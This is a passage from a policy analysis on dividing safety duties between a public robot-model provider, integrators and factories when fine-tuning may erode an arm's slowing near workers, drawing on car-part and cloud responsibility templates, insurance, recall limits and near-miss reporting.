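Central tuning fails at r = 0.3 and passes at r = 0.6. More users can make up for poor survival. At r = 0.3, the provider would break even with 667 factories. Local repair is worthwhile when it costs less than (1 − r) · d, as shown in the last column.

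Nobody has measured r for an arm's caution near people, so a ministry can't yet do this calculation with real figures. The value of d also varies between cells and is small where the protective stop already prevents most collisions.

If every factory repairs the loss, each gets the full benefit whatever the value of r. The provider's work is then worth what it saves the factories. Suppose it would cost a factory ¥900,000 to build the slowing behaviour from nothing, but only ¥300,000 to restore it with the provider's tuned model, recordings and test. The provider saves 400 factories a total of ¥240 million, more than the ¥200 million it spent. Central tuning can therefore be worthwhile even at r = 0.3, if it makes the repair cheap enough.

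### What the sums leave out

The model adds up average harm and doesn't account for whether the injuries happen all at once. If each of 400 cells has an independent 1% chance of an injury this year, the average is four injuries, and more than ten would be very unlikely. If instead all 400 cells share a fault, and there is a 1% chance each year that something triggers it in all of them, the average is still four, but about one year in a hundred would have 400 injuries. If most state-supported companies build on the national model, as METI wants, they will share its safety tuning and also any mistakes in the model.

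Small firms also can't lose more than they own. An integrator with ¥5 million in assets could pay only a quarter of the damages for a ¥20 million injury. At r = 0.3, restoring the lost caution would prevent ¥700,000 of expected harm but save this firm only ¥175,000. The firm would therefore skip a ¥300,000 repair, even though it would prevent more harm than it cost, and larger damages awards wouldn't change that decision.

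Neither the provider nor the integrator has all the information needed to answer Calabresi and Hirschoff's question. The provider can estimate r by fine-tuning copies of its own model. The integrator can estimate d because it knows how often workers reach into the bin and how well the stop protects them. *Mapping AI Policy* shows that it can be hard to identify a single cheapest avoider even in a simpler case, where a reader relies on false medical advice from an AI system. The developer, the company that deployed the system, the platform that spread the answer and the reader could each have prevented the harm at some cost.

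### Rules for integrators alone can backfire

The sums also treat each party's effort as fixed, although a duty on one party can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game. A general developer first chooses how safe to make a model, and a specialist then makes it safer while adapting it. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and the two share it. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. If they share revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

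| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | Almost 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the developer stops spending on safety because the law makes the specialist do the work, so the product becomes slightly less safe than with no rule. When both have to meet a suitable minimum, each can rely on the other's effort, and both earn more.

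The game's numbers don't apply to the bin-picking cell, because a public provider that gives its weights away gets no share of the revenue, and because fine-tuning in the game can only add safety. But a government could face a similar incentive. If integrators bear all the responsibility, a ministry that wants companies to adopt its model quickly has less reason to pay for safety tuning.

### A template from car parts

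Suppliers of car parts often don't know which vehicle a part will end up in. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, therefore lets them develop a "safety element out of context", such as a microcontroller or a software library. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier makes assumptions about the vehicle, including its hazards and its other safeguards, and tests the part against them. The supplier then states in a safety manual what it guarantees about the part and what the vehicle must provide. If the carmaker breaks an assumption, the safety argument no longer holds.

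*Best Practice Guideline*, from the German industry association ZVEI, requires the carmaker to check that the supplier's assumed safety requirements match those of the real vehicle and that every assumption about use holds. If either check fails, the carmaker must add other safeguards or do without the part. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker Microchip's safety documentation, likewise requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil all the assumptions.

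A safety manual for the bin-picking model might include these entries:

- Tested behaviour: on the provider's own arm, the model slowed to 25 centimetres a second or less in 98 of 100 trials when a hand came within half a metre.
- Assumptions about the cell: a camera sees the whole bin, and a safety function stops the arm whatever the model does.
- Assumptions about fine-tuning: at least one demonstration in six includes a hand, and no data-preparation step deletes pauses.
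- Required check: the integrator repeats the trials after every round of fine-tuning.

The manual also has to cover fine-tuning, which goes beyond the car template. ZVEI describes these elements as parts that different projects can reuse "without modification", but a factory nearly always has to modify a robot model.

The required check needs adapting too. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes a test suite for checking that software behaves identically after integration. But fine-tuning should change a robot arm's behaviour, because it teaches the arm a new job. The provider would have to say which behaviours must be preserved and how much each may vary.

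General-purpose parts also contain functions that a particular vehicle doesn't need. ISO 26262 allows these functions if the user can make sure they stay inactive, and ZVEI suggests ways to do this, such as monitoring which functions the program calls. An integrator can't do the same with a robot model. The arm may still be able to pick up a deburring tool, and nobody can find the weights responsible and switch them off, so the integrator has to keep the tool out of reach.

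Intertek reports that most integration problems with these elements come from violated assumptions rather than technical failures, and that users often neglect the safety manual. A small firm that downloads a free model may well be less careful than a carmaker. The method also has no formal status outside ISO 26262. Machinery standards have their own system of certified subsystems, so a robot model's provider could write a manual in the same format but couldn't present it as certification.

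### A template from cloud computing

Cloud companies publish tables that divide security work between themselves and their customers. Typically, the company secures the buildings and servers, and the customer decides who may see its data. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) by CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, extends this idea to AI systems, from the model up to the business that uses it. Its main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, even if others help.

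For fine-tuning on a hosted platform, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable, while the application developer does much of the work. But a customer that runs an open model on infrastructure it controls has "complete responsibility for model safety and security", and the bin-picking integrator would be in the same position.

The difference arises because a company that hosts fine-tuning can inspect each job and quickly withdraw a faulty model, while a provider of downloadable weights can do neither. The weights provider can still do work before release and publish material online. CoSAI expects model providers in general to test safety, document intended uses and publish the weaknesses they find.

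When an integrator rents computers for fine-tuning, the cloud provider becomes a third party in the division of duties. Nscale, a cloud company, states in its responsibility table that it operates and secures the platform, while customers own their content and configuration. The integrator would still be responsible for what the arm learned from its 200 demonstrations.

CoSAI wrote its framework for software, so it needs changes for use in a factory. One of its example tables allows up to ten seconds for an immediate halt after a safety violation. An arm moving at one metre a second would travel ten metres in that time. The framework leaves penalties and liability to laws and contracts, so a provider could accept every duty in such a table and still owe the integrator nothing if it failed to carry them out.

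### Insurers and public test centres

An insurer can enforce a duty that no regulator checks. It could refuse to cover a cell, or charge more, if the integrator has no test record for the current weights. If a cell has a 1% chance each year of a ¥20 million injury, the expected cost is ¥200,000 a year. An insurer that believed retesting halved the risk could offer a discount of up to ¥100,000 a year. Compulsory cover would also help when the integrator is a small firm, because an injured worker could collect from the insurer even if the firm went bankrupt. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, is a precedent. It insured against boiler explosions and had its own engineers carry out inspections.

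Fine-tuned robots are harder to insure than boilers. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for these robots. A fault in a widely used model could also produce hundreds of claims in a month. An insurer might therefore limit what it pays for any one version of a model, and the state could cover losses above that limit. This seems fair when the state has promoted the model, although it would weaken the insurer's reason to check for faults.

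Public test centres could help integrators that can't afford their own equipment. A centre for testing the safety of service robots opened in Tsukuba, Japan, in 2010 with support from NEDO. Capacity would be a problem if every change needed an official test. A rig that handles one model a day could test about 240 a year, so 400 factories that fine-tune four times a year would need seven rigs.

A test centre also can't reproduce the dirt, worn grippers and shifted cameras that Jayaraj describes. It would do more good by developing the dummy-hand test, lending out the equipment and checking a sample of the integrators' own results.

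### Why nobody can recall published weights

A carmaker that finds a faulty brake can trace the affected cars through registration records and replace the part. A model provider can delete a faulty model from its website, but copies remain on factory computers, in backups and on other sites. Other companies may have published their own versions under new names.

Even a factory willing to update its robots can't simply install the provider's corrected weights. If the released weights are θ and fine-tuning changed them by Δθ, the robot cell runs on θ + Δθ. Installing the corrected weights, θ′, alone would remove the fine-tuning the arm needs for its picking job. The factory could try θ′ + Δθ, but Δθ was trained for the old weights, so the arm might pick badly or still fail to slow down. These risks remain with LoRA, which makes the swap easy because it can keep Δθ in a separate file.

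The reliable method is to fine-tune θ′ on the original recordings and repeat all the tests. The integrator can do this only if it has kept the recordings and settings. For models that other companies trained on generated data, there is no file to replace, so the provider has to warn everyone who used the data.

A recall of open weights therefore amounts to a warning. A good warning lists the affected versions and the conditions that trigger the fault, and it includes a test for the fault and a recommended temporary measure, such as a lower speed limit. Noetra could send it directly to registered users, but not to anyone who got a copy of the weights from them.

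### Reporting near misses

A rare fault will hardly ever show up at a single factory. If a tuned arm fails to slow in one of every 100,000 reaches into the bin, a factory with ten reaches a shift and 250 shifts a year would average one failure in 40 years. Across 400 such factories, there would be about ten failures a year, but somebody has to collect the reports to notice that they have a common cause.

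Jayaraj is sceptical that robot companies can pool such data. Customers' processes differ, their contracts restrict what data others may use, and a fault on one production line often doesn't occur on the next. A video of a failure may not be enough, because engineers also need to know the state of the controller, the physical cause and how staff got the cell running again.

A short report could avoid some of these problems. It might give the base model's version, a checksum of the tuned weights, the arm's speed, its distance from the person and whether the protective stop acted. None of this requires production figures or pictures of the factory.

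If the duty to warn makes providers reluctant to collect reports, a neutral body could receive them instead. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976 and removes names before sharing what it learns. In its basic plan for FRONTia, NEDO suggests interviewing companies that use the model and getting their feedback as a way to judge the project's results. NEDO could ask about near misses in the same interviews.

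### A draft for the bin-picking cell

The table applies CoSAI's principle of one accountable party to the bin-picking cell. It is a proposal, and current law doesn't impose all of these duties.

| Duty | Accountable party | What that party does | What others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline tests | Public provider | Tests the arm near a dummy hand before and after a trial picking job; publishes the method and results | Integrators report where the test doesn't suit their arms |
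| Fine-tuning guidance | Public provider | Says which parts to freeze, which recordings to add and which assumptions must hold | Integrators share what worked |
| Retesting | Whoever fine-tuned the model | Repeats the hand test in the cell and records the result with a checksum of the weights | The provider supplies the test; the factory makes time for it |
| Safeguards | Integrator | Sets the scanner's field from an enforced speed limit, without relying on the model | The factory keeps the settings unchanged |
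| Incident reports | Factory | Reports injuries and near misses to the integrator and the provider | The provider looks for patterns and warns other users |
| Fixing the released model | Public provider | Publishes a warning, a corrected version and a test for the fault | Integrators confirm whether the correction works |
| Fixing the cell | Integrator, under a service contract | Fine-tunes the corrected model, retests it and installs it | The factory stops or slows the arm in the meantime |

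Whoever trains the model has the duty to retest it, so that duty passes to the factory if its own engineer does the fine-tuning. Without a service contract, the factory would also have to arrange the repair itself.

Contracts and licences could make these duties binding. NEDO could write the provider's duties into its contract with Noetra, and the integrator and factory could divide theirs in the contract of sale. A licence could cover firms that pass on their own versions of the model. Qi and colleagues suggest a licence that requires a fine-tuned model to pass the original developer's safety checks before anyone releases it.

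*Mapping AI Policy* notes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the size of the penalty. This favours duties that leave a record. An inspector can check within minutes whether the checksum in a test report matches the weights in the cell, but a general duty to "consider model risks" gives the inspector nothing to compare. A factory that fine-tuned its model every week would spend roughly 100 hours a year on the two-hour hand test, so it would have good reason to combine its changes into fewer updates.
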